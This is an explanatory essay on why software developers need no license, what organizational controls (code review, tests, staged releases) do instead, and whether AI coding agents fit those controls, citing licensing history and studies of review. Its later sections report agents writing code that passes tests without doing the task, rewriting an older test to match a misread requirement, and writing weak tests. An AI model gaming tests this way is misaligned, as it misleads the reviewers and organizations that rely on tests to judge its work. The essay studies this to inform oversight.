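# Organizational Controls in Place of Licensed Practitioners in Software, and Whether AI Agents Fit Them

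## Why most software developers need no license, and what is used instead

In the United States, a physician, an electrician or a barber needs a state license before taking paying customers. Most software developers need no license, including most who write software for aircraft and implanted medical devices. Their employers rely instead on organizational controls, which are rules or steps an organization uses to check or limit changes to its software, whoever wrote them. These controls were developed for human programmers, but organizations now also apply them to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a software task over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a test runner. No board examines an agent before it starts work, so it matters a good deal how far the controls can substitute for a license.

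### The four jobs of a license

A license is legal permission to practice an occupation or use its title. An authority grants it to an individual who has passed tests of competence, and can later revoke it. In *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018) distinguish licensing from two looser forms of regulation. Under registration, practitioners file their names, addresses and qualifications with a government agency before they start work. Under certification, an examining body vouches for those who pass, but anyone else may still do the work. Licensing makes it illegal to work for pay without first meeting the government's standard. By 2008, about 29 percent of American workers held a government license. The Archbridge Institute's *Book Review* gives a newer figure of more than 21 percent, from official survey data.

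A license serves four purposes. First, it screens people before they practice. For the US Professional Engineer (PE) license, the model law described in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) requires an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour examination on fundamentals, four years of acceptable experience, a second examination, and written recommendations from other professional engineers. Second, the license gives its holder a personal duty. In *Licensure Exemptions*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants someone in every chain of decision to owe a duty to safety "that overrides all other considerations," presumably including an employer's wishes. Third, the licensing authority can revoke the license or fine the holder for practicing beyond their competence. Fourth, strangers can rely on the license, so a patient does not have to ask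 for a surgeon's examination results.

Licenses do these jobs only roughly. Most states print only "Professional Engineer" on the PE license, with no subfield, and let holders judge whether they are competent to do a particular task.

### One small change and five controls

Suppose a developer at an online store changes one line of code so that the store rounds sales tax to the nearest cent instead of down. The developer submits the line as a pull request, a proposed code change to be checked before anyone accepts it.

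Automated tests start at once. These small programs run the new code on shopping baskets whose correct tax is already known and compare the results. The tests are a gate, a check that a change must pass before it moves to the next stage, so a wrong total stops the change.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared code. The reviewer might ask, for example, whether the tax authority allows rounding in the direction the code uses. Once the reviewer approves the change, the developer can merge it.

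Change management is the procedure by which people request, assess, approve, record and, if necessary, undo changes to running systems. Here it governs the step from the shared code to the running store. For a one-line change, it may consist of a short record, a release time and a plan to revert the change by making another that undoes it.

Separation of duties means that no one person may take a sensitive change from writing to release alone. Because the line of code affects what customers pay, the store's release system prevents its author from approving and releasing it alone.

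If the new rounding overcharges several thousand people, a blameless postmortem follows. This is a written inquiry that looks for causes in the system and does not punish the people involved. It might find that no test covered refunds and recommend adding one.

No one asks to see the developer's qualifications, except perhaps the employer at hiring. That check happens once and in private, and the store's customers know nothing about it.

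### Texas, the ACM and an examination that few people took

In June 1998, however, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board in the US to adopt software engineering as a discipline in which it would issue licenses. At about the same time, it asked two societies to help define what an examination should require. These were the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, and the IEEE Computer Society, its counterpart within the electrical engineers' institute. The two had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, and in 1998 they set up a permanent joint body for this work, the Software Engineering Coordinating Committee.

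White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, recount that the ACM's council took advice from a panel and declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would do little for software quality. In June 2000 the council withdrew the ACM from the joint committee because it thought that the Texas request was taking over the committee's work and that the committee wrongly assumed the PE system suited software. PE candidates had to answer questions on fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take time away from more relevant study. More fundamentally, the council worried that the public would read a license as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce dependable software, and it believed the field knew too little to give that assurance.

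An earlier account of the ACM's reasons, *Not Now, Not Like This*, reports that when the panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board's representatives replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel agreed that no form of licensing then possible could do that. Its members disagreed about how to respond, and some thought the ACM should help because licensing was coming anyway. The article also reports that the Texas scheme applied to consultants but not to employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems.

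Two professors who had been skeptical of the Texas decision from the start reviewed it four years later in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They judged that it had produced "practically no effect, either positive or negative," and said that no student had asked them about it.

The engineering societies continued to push for licensing software engineers. After Texas closed its experience-only route to the license in 2006, software candidates there had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. In 2007 NSPE, several IEEE bodies and the Texas board formed a consortium to obtain a software engineering exam. NSPE's *Alliance Builds Support for Software Engineering PE Exam* (2009) reports a survey sent to 3,500 members of the IEEE Computer Society, of whom 781 responded. Three in five respondents said that software engineers whose work affects public health,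 safety and welfare should hold a license. Sixteen percent of respondents were already PEs, which suggests that people who favored licensing were more likely to respond.

The software engineering PE examination ran for the first time in 2013. NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the PE examinations, counted 81 candidates over the first five sittings. In February 2018 its board decided that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. The often-repeated figure of 81 leaves out the final two sittings; 19 people had registered for the first of them. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the software examination had 15 first-time takers in April 2017, while other small examinations had more, with 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 in chemical engineering. NCEES's director of exam services, Tim Miller,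 told NSPE that it is hard to get people to sit an examination in an occupation that state boards do not regulate. That seems right, and it makes the low turnout limited evidence of what developers think of licensing in principle, since few people will take a hard examination that neither the law nor an employer requires.

### The argument over licensing

The computer scientist David Parnas has argued for licensing for two decades. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, starts with why other professions acquired licenses. Buyers could not tell qualified engineers from the rest, so legislatures created authorities to do it for them. Bad work could also endanger the public, so legislatures reserved certain work for license holders, which Parnas calls demand-side legislation. Parnas thinks software now meets both conditions, and cites stolen data, failed government systems and the two crashes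 of the Boeing 737 MAX. Employers and customers currently judge a developer's competence without help from any authority. NSPE made the narrower claim that state boards should regulate engineers with a significant role in critical systems, such as those for emergency dispatch and electrical power grids.

Parnas remarks, almost in passing, that some employers will dislike licensing because licensed engineers are supposed to put public safety before the employer's profit. This seems to be the strongest point in this case. No organizational control creates that duty by itself, since the same company usually pays the reviewer, the release manager and the person who writes the postmortem.

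Knight and Leveson chaired the ACM task force on licensing for safety-critical software, which unanimously opposed the PE license. They objected partly to the exam. NCEES had switched to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective grading, and Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could reasonably test skill in safety-critical software. Updating an exam typically took three years, which was too slow for the field, and there was no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge from which to set questions. Parnas concedes this last point, but argues that because facts about tools go out of date, a licensing authority should instead list the capabilities a developer needs, such as the ability to apply a few lasting design principles. This answers the objection about slow updates fairly well, but if anything it strengthens the objection to multiple choice, because the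 ability to design is harder to test that way than knowledge of facts. Parnas also acknowledges that the field has not agreed on the list of capabilities.

It is also unclear who would need the license. Knight and Leveson list requirements writers, coders, testers, project managers and the person who configures an off-the-shelf business system. In construction, they explain, the law requires a license only for the individual who authorizes a design for submission to the state, however many unlicensed people worked on it. This suggests that software could also have a licensed signatory. But a signature on a building plan is meaningful partly because building codes exist, and *Not Now, Not Like This* points out that nothing comparable existed for programs.

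The two sides also disagree about legal liability. When Knight and Leveson wrote, US courts had consistently refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Licensing would allow such suits, and Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would then decide what counts as good engineering. Supporters of licensing may well see this liability as a benefit, since a personal duty does little if nobody can enforce it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the pass mark. Knight and Leveson object that the PE examination tests for minimal competence and so would barely affect the quality of safety-critical software. Supporters can accept that and reply that they only want the exam to keep out people who are plainly unqualified.

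The opponents have the stronger argument about the PE license as it stood, but they did not claim that a company's internal checks would be enough. Knight and Leveson's alternatives include government oversight, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection and certification of software, much of which involves people outside the company.

Research on other occupations gives licensing only modest support. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied transactions on a large online platform for home improvement. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified license, and stricter state requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, reports in *Prior Research Findings* that most studies since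 the 1970s find either no relationship between licensing and service quality or a mixed one. Its list of *Relevant Prior Literature* includes some favorable results, such as a 1986 study of consumer complaints about real estate brokers. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) concludes that both public and private interests contributed to the spread of licensing, and that an occupation was more likely to be regulated once it had a state professional association.

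It is unclear how much of this applies to software. Homeowners can judge whether tiles are straight, but their satisfaction scores will not reflect a wiring fault that starts a fire six years later. Defects in safety-critical software can similarly stay hidden until they cause harm.

### Engineers who need no license either

Most American engineers have no license, so software is less of an exception than the comparison with surgeons suggests. Hur and colleagues report that 31 percent of civil engineers and about 9 percent of both electrical and industrial engineers were licensed in 2012. The civil engineers' share had been 44 percent in 1995. Licensing statutes cover the vast majority of engineers, but most never obtain a license, largely because of a set of exceptions known as the industrial exemption.

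Florida's exemption is fairly typical. Bracken, an engineer and former chair of the state's licensing board, quotes the statute, which exempts a corporation's regular full-time employees from the license if the corporation is not in the business of engineering as such and their work is limited to designing, making and servicing manufactured products. It also exempts the employees of regulated public utilities, and defense, space and aerospace companies and their contractors. The exemption does not let these people call themselves professional engineers or sell engineering services to the public. Texas has a similar provision. LegalFix's *Subchapter B. Exemptions* reproduces the headings of the state's engineering act, which include one for employees of a private corporation or business entity and another for employees of certain utilities. Such an exemption would explain the narrow reach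 of the Texas software license.

Bracken, drawing on a paper by the legal scholar Paul Spinden, relates that industrial firms and utilities campaigned against the spread of licensing laws around 1940. They asked legislatures to exempt their employees rather than repeal the laws. They argued that licensing was unnecessary as long as a firm took responsibility for its engineers' work and was liable for their negligence, which reads like an early defense of organizational controls. NSPE notes that some regard the exemption as a concession needed to overcome industry's opposition to the laws. Exemptions now exist, to varying degrees, in 53 US states and territories, according to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*.

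Under such an arrangement, the firm takes over the four jobs of the license. It screens engineers when it hires them. It answers for their work, so that each engineer does not have to bear a personal duty. The public relies on the company's liability and on product safety standards, and does not have to know who designed the product. The firm is worst at keeping careless engineers out of the profession, since it can dismiss them but cannot stop a competitor from hiring them.

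Licensed engineers have never accepted the industry exemptions from licensing. In 2012 NCEES voted to amend its model law to require that a licensed engineer take charge of the design of any product, machine or system that can affect public safety. NSPE's *NCEES Takes On Industry Exemptions, Approves Computer-Based PE Exams* (2012) notes that the change would bind nobody until states adopted it. NSPE still calls for an end to the exemptions. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, sided with employers on one practical point. It argued that state licensing laws differ so much that, without the exemption, an engineer in charge may need several licenses, which would add costs for the engineer and the company with no added benefit to the public.

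### The exception for trading algorithms

At least one group of software developers does need something close to a license. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, proposed in *Registration of Associated Persons Who Develop Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2015) to require developers of trading algorithms to register with it. FINRA was concerned that they might not know the securities rules their programs had to obey. The requirement took effect on January 30, 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*.

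FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires a person at a member firm to register as a Securities Trader if he or she is "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of an algorithmic trading strategy in shares, preferred stock or convertible debt. Anyone responsible for the day-to-day supervision or direction of that work must also register. An algorithmic trading strategy is an automated system that generates or routes orders, excluding systems that only route whole orders to a market. New registrants must pass two examinations, a general one on the securities industry and one for traders. FINRA calls this registration, but in the economists' terms it is nearer to licensure, because the person may not do the job without it.

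The requirement still stands. FINRA (2026) restated in a July filing that people must register in the category that fits their functions, and must first pass the examinations. FINRA's *Notices* for 2026, up to the start of December, announce no change to the Securities Trader category. The closest change is that, from January 19, 2027, people who have failed an examination may retake it sooner.

Even under FINRA's rule, most people who touch the code need not register. Whoever is primarily responsible must. The National Law Review adds that a strategy designed and developed solely by an outside party does not trigger the requirement, although a registered trader must make any significant modification in-house. FINRA therefore licenses the person in charge of a program and leaves oversight of the other programmers to the firm, much as states license the engineer who signs the drawings. The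 rule's wording seems to cover that person even where an agent wrote every line, though it does not mention AI.

### The ordinary-contributor argument

If organizations assure the quality of software by checking changes, and have mostly managed without checking credentials, an agent's lack of credentials may not seem to matter. The agent opens a pull request like anyone else, and its change goes through the same tests and review and needs the same permission to go live. According to this ordinary-contributor argument, agents need no special rules because the controls check every change, whoever made it. The argument rests on five premises.

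1. Review judges the change and not its author. If the rounding of the sales tax is right, it is right whether a senior developer, a trainee or an agent wrote the line.
2. Tests catch agents' mistakes as well as they catch people's.
3. Whoever approves a change is independent of whoever wrote it.
4. Someone can explain the change and answer for it, both before release and after a failure.
5. Reviewers can keep pace with the changes that arrive.

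The conclusion is that an organization can admit an agent as an ordinary contributor without changing its controls. This conclusion depends on all five premises because each is needed to protect a different part of the process. For example, passing tests does not make a change safer if nobody can explain it. Organizations seldom had to state the last three premises when authors were human, because two colleagues were separate people, the author of a puzzling change could usually explain its purpose, and nobody could write code fast enough to overwhelm reviewers for long.

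## What code review checks, and how far it depends on knowing the author

The first premise of the ordinary-contributor argument is that review judges the change and not its author. Reviewers do see the new code rather than the developer's diploma, but they have always used other information too, and how much they need depends on what they want the review to achieve.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

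*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a formal procedure that IBM had used for about three years. A team of about four people read a program's design, and later its code, before anyone tested it. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, led the designer, the coder and a tester. Each member first studied the material alone. The team then met, and one member, usually the coder, explained the logic aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. The team recorded each error and its type but left the solution for later. Fagan advised stopping after two hours, because teams found fewer errors after that. The coder then made the corrections and the moderator checked them. If the corrections affected more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

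Fagan measured an inspection by its error detection efficiency, the share of a product's existing errors that it finds. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement business program written by two programmers found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers' testing found another eight per thousand, and six months of use turned up no more, so the inspections had found 82 percent of the known errors. In one case in IBM's own systems programming, the share was about two thirds. The true efficiency was probably lower, because undiscovered errors cannot be counted. The Aetna figure also comes from a single small program.

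Inspections were slow and hard to schedule, and many organizations never adopted them. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) recount in *Modern Code Review* that until the late 2000s most large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, reviewed changes by email. Some let trusted contributors add code before it was reviewed. Tools then automated the logistics. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer copies a project's repository (the shared store of its code), edits the copy and opens a pull request. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the added and removed lines, and writes comments beside particular lines. The author replies or revises until the reviewer approves, and someone merges the change. This process has no meeting, moderator or required checklist. The author explains the change only in a written description and in replies to comments, and no longer talks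 anyone through the logic.

### What reviewers look for and what they find

Developers now expect code review to find defects, keep the code readable and in line with the team's conventions, spread knowledge of the code, and let colleagues know what is changing. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared these expectations with what reviews at Microsoft produced. The researchers observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments from 200 discussions, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top motive for 44 percent of the programmers, and improving the code for 39 percent. But only 14 percent of the comments concerned defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer names or the removal of unused code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, and only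 five of the 570 comments concerned security.

Two years later Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, gave similar figures from Microsoft's wider data. About 15 percent of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. These figures do not support so strong a title. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments about defects does not measure the rate at which reviewers detect them. If three of a review's twenty comments are about defects, the reviewers may have caught every defect in the change or only three out of thirty. Fagan's measure requires the total number of errors, which comment counts do not provide.

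A better test is whether well-reviewed code has fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, an application framework, and VTK and ITK, two image-processing toolkits. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a directory of code) in the six months after release, and fitted a regression that controlled for the component's size, complexity, earlier defects and number of authors. Components with a larger share of reviewed changes tended to have fewer defects, but the effect was statistically significant in only two of the four releases.

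The raw counts also vary between releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 18 percent of the fully reviewed components had defects after release, compared with 23 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. In Qt 5.1.0, the figures were 11 percent and 35 percent. But after the regression adjusted for other factors, review coverage was associated with defects in 5.0.0 and not in 5.1.0. Review and quality are probably linked, but this is weak support for a control that so many organizations rely on.

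How people reviewed was more consistently linked to defects. McIntosh and colleagues next examined components whose every change had been reviewed, leaving out VTK because too few of its components qualified. In all three remaining releases, components had more defects when reviewers approved a larger share of changes without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects in a typical component if authors alone had approved at least 84 percent of its changes. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh et al., 2015) also linked reviewers' expertise in the relevant code to quality. These are correlations, and a team that discusses its changes may also be careful in other ways.

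One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. The researchers interviewed 12 staff, surveyed 44 developers about a recent change, and analyzed records of some nine million reviewed changes. All 44 developers called review at Google valuable, though only two said the comments on their recent change had found a bug.

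The evidence for code review is therefore strongest on readability and conventions, which most comments address. It is reasonable on defects, provided that someone reads the code carefully, and only suggestive on the spread of knowledge. At Google, developers who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others. Sadowski and colleagues suppose that the difference arises because authors learn and reviewers need to ask less over time, but reviewers may also read established colleagues' changes less closely. The evidence that review creates shared awareness comes mostly from what people told the researchers. Some Microsoft managers valued this awareness because it meant nobody could change the code in secret.

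### Speed, size and familiarity

Fagan's teams covered about 150 lines of systems code per hour in inspection meetings, after preparing at about 125 lines per hour. McIntosh and colleagues used a limit of 200 lines per hour for careful reading, based on earlier research, and counted a review as hasty if the change was approved faster than that. Hasty review predicted defects in one of the three releases they studied. The measure misses many rushed reviews because it includes time when nobody is reading the change, so a review isn't counted as hasty if the reviewer waits two days and then skims the change in a minute.

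Reviewers can feasibly read a change carefully if it is small. The median change at Google altered 24 lines, which would take about ten minutes at Fagan's meeting pace. A change of 1,000 lines would take nearly seven hours, or four of Fagan's sessions. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as changes grew, but the drop was noticeable only in changes of about 20 files or more.

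Familiarity with the code seems to matter at least as much. Code authors at Microsoft judged a third of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, but two thirds by the reviewer's third review of it. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82 percent of programmers said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, and many described it as deeper and more likely to find subtle defects. A reviewer who doesn't know the code needs context, and usually gets it from the author.

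### An agent in the author's seat

A reviewer who received the one-line change to the online store's sales tax from a colleague would probably consider who wrote it, ask why it was made if the reason was unclear, and explain any mistakes. Each of these habits changes when the author is an agent.

An author's record affects how a change is treated before anyone reads it. The projects that let trusted contributors add code before review relied on that record openly, and Google built it into its rules. Approval there requires someone with ownership of the code, meaning responsibility for that part of it, and someone with "readability" in the programming language. *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* explains that experts grant the readability certificate once a developer has shown the ability to apply the company's style and conventions. Since authors often hold one or both of these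 qualifications themselves, a single reviewer is usually enough. Readability is close to a small private license, an example of how organizations that need no license from the state still care about credentials.

Reviewers have some reason to care who wrote a change. In every model that McIntosh and colleagues fitted, components with more "minor authors", people who had each made less than 5 percent of the component's changes, had more defects. This held even among components in which every change had been reviewed. Code with many occasional authors may be difficult for other reasons, so the finding does not prove that inexperience caused the defects. But if review made authorship irrelevant, the number of minor authors would probably not predict defects so reliably.

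An agent can build up a record too, and much faster than a person, but it is harder to know what that record describes. A developer who handled refunds well in March will very likely handle them well in June. An agent's vendor may replace the underlying model in between and keep the account name, and the same account may act for forty employees whose instructions vary in clarity. A company could keep separate records for each model version and kind of task, which would give reviewers much of what they used to know about a colleague, but those records would go out of date with each new version.

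Asking the author is harder to replace. The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said their main difficulty was understanding a change, and one senior developer singled out understanding the reason for the change. Reviewers wrote to the author, and in 20 to 40 percent of cases went to talk in person. An agent will answer questions at once and at any length, and it can often explain how the code works. But the reason for the tax change may be in a letter from the tax authority that a manager read before assigning the task. If the manager left this out of the instructions, the agent can only give a plausible guess, and the reviewer may not be able to tell that it is guessing. Reviewers can still ask for the reason if they can find the person who assigned the task.

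*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi et al., 2026) found that most human interventions on agents' pull requests offered guidance, which included enforcing a project's conventions and explaining its context. Such guidance helps a junior developer make better changes later. An agent usually applies the correction to the current pull request and may repeat the mistake in its next task, unless someone adds the lesson to the standing instructions it reads at the start. A review comment does not update those instructions by itself. Once the lesson is added, it reaches every later task, so it has a wider effect than a remark to a single trainee.

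The reviewer's own learning also matters more when an agent writes the change. At least two people know the code when one person writes it and another reviews it, but the reviewer may be the only person who knows an agent's code, and perhaps nobody does if the reviewer skims it.

### How people have reviewed agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories, those with at least 100 stars. The data came from AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests first described in 2025. No review was recorded for 20,621 of them. Among the 12,975 with a recorded review, only agents reviewed 7,625 (58.8 percent), only people reviewed 1,316 (10.1 percent), and both reviewed 4,034 (31.1 percent). The paper's text gives 40.34 percent for the last group, which does not match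 its counts. People therefore took part in recorded reviews of 5,350 pull requests, or 15.9 percent of all those studied.

That number looks less alarming when compared with how human authors are treated. Duma and colleagues compared the two within repositories that had pull requests from both humans and AI agents.

| | Agents' pull requests, all popular repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
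|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With a recorded human part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those reviewed: by agents only | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed: by both | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |

In the shared repositories, people visibly took part in about three in ten pull requests, whoever the author was. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to reflect the repositories where they work more than how reviewers treat them. This measure supports the first premise fairly well.

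The content of people's comments differed more. On human authors' pull requests, 94 percent of human comments were ordinary review remarks and under 2 percent were commands to an agent. On agents' pull requests, 66 percent were ordinary remarks and 26 percent were commands, such as an instruction to fix a failing check. A reviewer may write a command after reading the code closely, or may pass on an error message after barely looking at it. Ordinary remarks are also a broad category, which includes "thanks" and a bare "looks good to me."

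These figures don't show how many changes went unread. A project maintainer can read every line of a change and approve it without a written comment. Duma and colleagues had to count those changes as unreviewed. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If agents mostly submitted small, routine fixes, equal attention would mean something different than if they submitted large new features.

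### Duplicate code that reviewers may miss

Some faults are hard to see in a diff. Suppose the store already has a function, a named and reusable piece of code, that rounds money correctly, and an agent writes a second one. The new function may be correct and pass every test. But if the rounding rules later change and a developer updates only one of the functions, the other will round money incorrectly.

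Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a project written in the Python language. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if their wording differs. For each pull request they compared every new function with every existing one and kept the highest similarity they found:

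redundancy of a pull request = the highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

Excluding functions that the author had only moved or renamed, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. More familiar measures, such as code complexity, differed little between the two groups.

The score is a rough guide to duplication. Two functions can resemble each other for good reasons, and the researchers checked only ten results by hand. If pull requests that add no function count as zero, agents would also score higher simply by adding functions more often. crewAI is only one project, and the agents studied there are now at least a year old. Newer agents may search the existing code more thoroughly.

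The same researchers then ran an emotion classifier over human review comments on a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant and that duplicates build up unnoticed.

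Reviewers may be more relaxed with agents' code, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers did not check whether reviewers were kinder to the pull requests that contained duplicates, and a reviewer may be calm with an agent because there is no colleague to be annoyed with. Other evidence points against relaxed reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The finding about duplicates matters even if the one about emotions does not hold up. Fagan's inspectors prepared by studying which errors had been common in recent work, and a reviewer of agents' code could likewise routinely search the repository for an existing function that does the same job.

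### Can a reviewer judge the text alone?

A defender of the first premise can grant most of this and still reply that reviewers ought to ignore the author. Code runs the same way whoever wrote it, and judging by reputation lets a respected developer's mistakes through and holds up a newcomer's good work. Fagan's procedure already tended this way, with a moderator from outside the project, a standard list of things to check, and a firm rule against managers using the results to appraise programmers. On this view, reviewers should have stopped judging by reputation long ago, and agents only expose the habit.

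A reviewer who approves a change because a friend wrote it is not reviewing it, and the text alone is enough to catch a misplaced comma or a missing check. But whether a change is right often depends on facts outside its text. A line that rounds to the nearest cent may work correctly and still be unlawful in a state with a different rule. A duplicate function is a fault only because another function in the repository already does the same thing. Reviewers of agents' work also seem to depend on the stated purpose of a change. Duma and colleagues cite research by Gong and others, which found that projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests when the descriptions did not match the code. A reviewer therefore needs the text, a statement of its purpose, and an existing knowledge of the surrounding code. None of these requires a human author, though somebody has to supply the purpose.

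Even this version runs into a problem of arithmetic. No review finds everything, so what gets through depends on what went in:

errors left after review = errors in the change × (1 − detection efficiency)

If review catches 80 percent of errors, close to the Aetna figure, a change with ten errors keeps two and a change with thirty keeps six. Even if the reviewer treats both authors impartially, the second author's code will still have three times as many errors when it is merged. The premise is right that a correct line is correct whoever wrote it, but it depends on the false assumption that approved lines are correct.

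By the same formula, an agent's approved changes will be safer than those of the developers it works beside if it makes fewer errors than they do and reviewers are as good at spotting its kinds of error as theirs. But an organization could learn this only by tracking how the agent's earlier changes turned out, so it would still need to know about the author.

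## What automated tests and staged releases can and cannot catch

The second premise of the ordinary-contributor argument is that tests catch agents' mistakes as well as they catch people's. This premise can fail because developers write tests with particular mistakes in mind, and they usually assume that the author of a change is trying to do the task and not merely to pass the tests. Agents can make mistakes the developers did not expect, or write code that passes the tests without doing the task. The premise looks safer than the one about review because a test gives the same result whoever wrote the code.

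### The gates in order

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the language's rules, for example by passing a word to a function that needs a number. It does not catch every program that follows the rules but does the wrong thing, for example by charging tax twice.

Unit tests check one small piece of the program, and integration tests run several pieces together. In the online store, a unit test might check the tax on a single item, while an integration test might place an order and check that the receipt matches the card charge. Integration tests catch faults between pieces, such as a tax function that returns cents when the checkout page uses dollars. Both depend on someone choosing the inputs that matter and working out the right answers.

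Static analysis examines code without running it, so it covers parts that no test reaches. It looks for patterns that usually mean a mistake, such as a variable used before it has a value. Security scans look for known dangers, including passwords left in the code and outside libraries with published flaws. These tools find only the kinds of fault that somebody has already described, but they still find many. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports that GitHub extended its security scans in 2026 to changes by other companies' agents. By GitHub's count, the scans had already stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities in its own agent's work.

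After the merge, an organization may release the change to a small share of users first, which engineers call a canary release. Monitoring software compares error rates and response times for these users with everyone else's. This can reveal faults that appear only with real customers and real data, provided that the fault affects something the organization measures and does so soon enough. If a fault affects a share *p* of orders, and the trial group places *n* orders, then

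chance that the fault occurs at least once in the trial = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a fault that affects one order in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 orders gives a chance of about 18 percent.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version of the software when a measurement crosses a set limit. It is fast, and nobody has to diagnose the fault first. But it only reverses the code change, so customers who were overcharged still need refunds, and deleted records stay deleted unless someone kept a copy.

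### A wrong answer that passes every test

Automated tests and staged releases compare software with criteria that someone wrote down earlier, such as an expected total or a limit on error rates. Passing therefore shows only that the software meets those criteria, which may not capture what anyone wanted.

Suppose state law requires a store to calculate sales tax on the total purchase and round once. A manager tells an AI agent to round sales tax to the nearest cent instead of rounding down. The agent interprets this as rounding the tax on each item, and writes both the function and its tests that way.

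| Basket, taxed at 8% | Old code | Agent's code | Agent's test expects | Law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item at $1.20 | 9 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Three items at $1.05 | 25 cents | 24 cents | 24 cents | 25 cents |

The code compiles, the tests pass and run every line of the new function, and the scans find nothing. During the canary release, customers pay as usual and don't report being charged a cent too little. An older test may have expected 25 cents for the second basket, but the agent had a reason to update it because the task was to change what customers pay.

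A person could make the same mistake and write the same tests. In either case, a second reading of the tax rule protects the store, but an organization loses that protection if it treats the author's tests as independent evidence that the code is correct.

One automated check on an author's tests is to run them on the old code, where they should fail. This rules out tests that would pass whatever the code did. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this check in a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. The tests written by the store's agent would meet this requirement, because they expect 10 and 24 cents where the old code gives 9 and 25.

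Many tests that agents write are weaker than the ones in this example. Bhati cites a 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues examined agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. The agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of these tests only showed what the code did and included few checks that the result was right. Telling agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change how many tasks they solved.

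### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests without being told who wrote each one. Five AI models had written these for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with human-screened tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of those, which shows how much maintainers' judgments vary, so METR treated 68 percent as a full score.

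On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the agents' pass rate on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' pull requests that passed. Some rejections were for style or project conventions, which the tests did not cover. Others were for faults that tests should catch, such as breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem.

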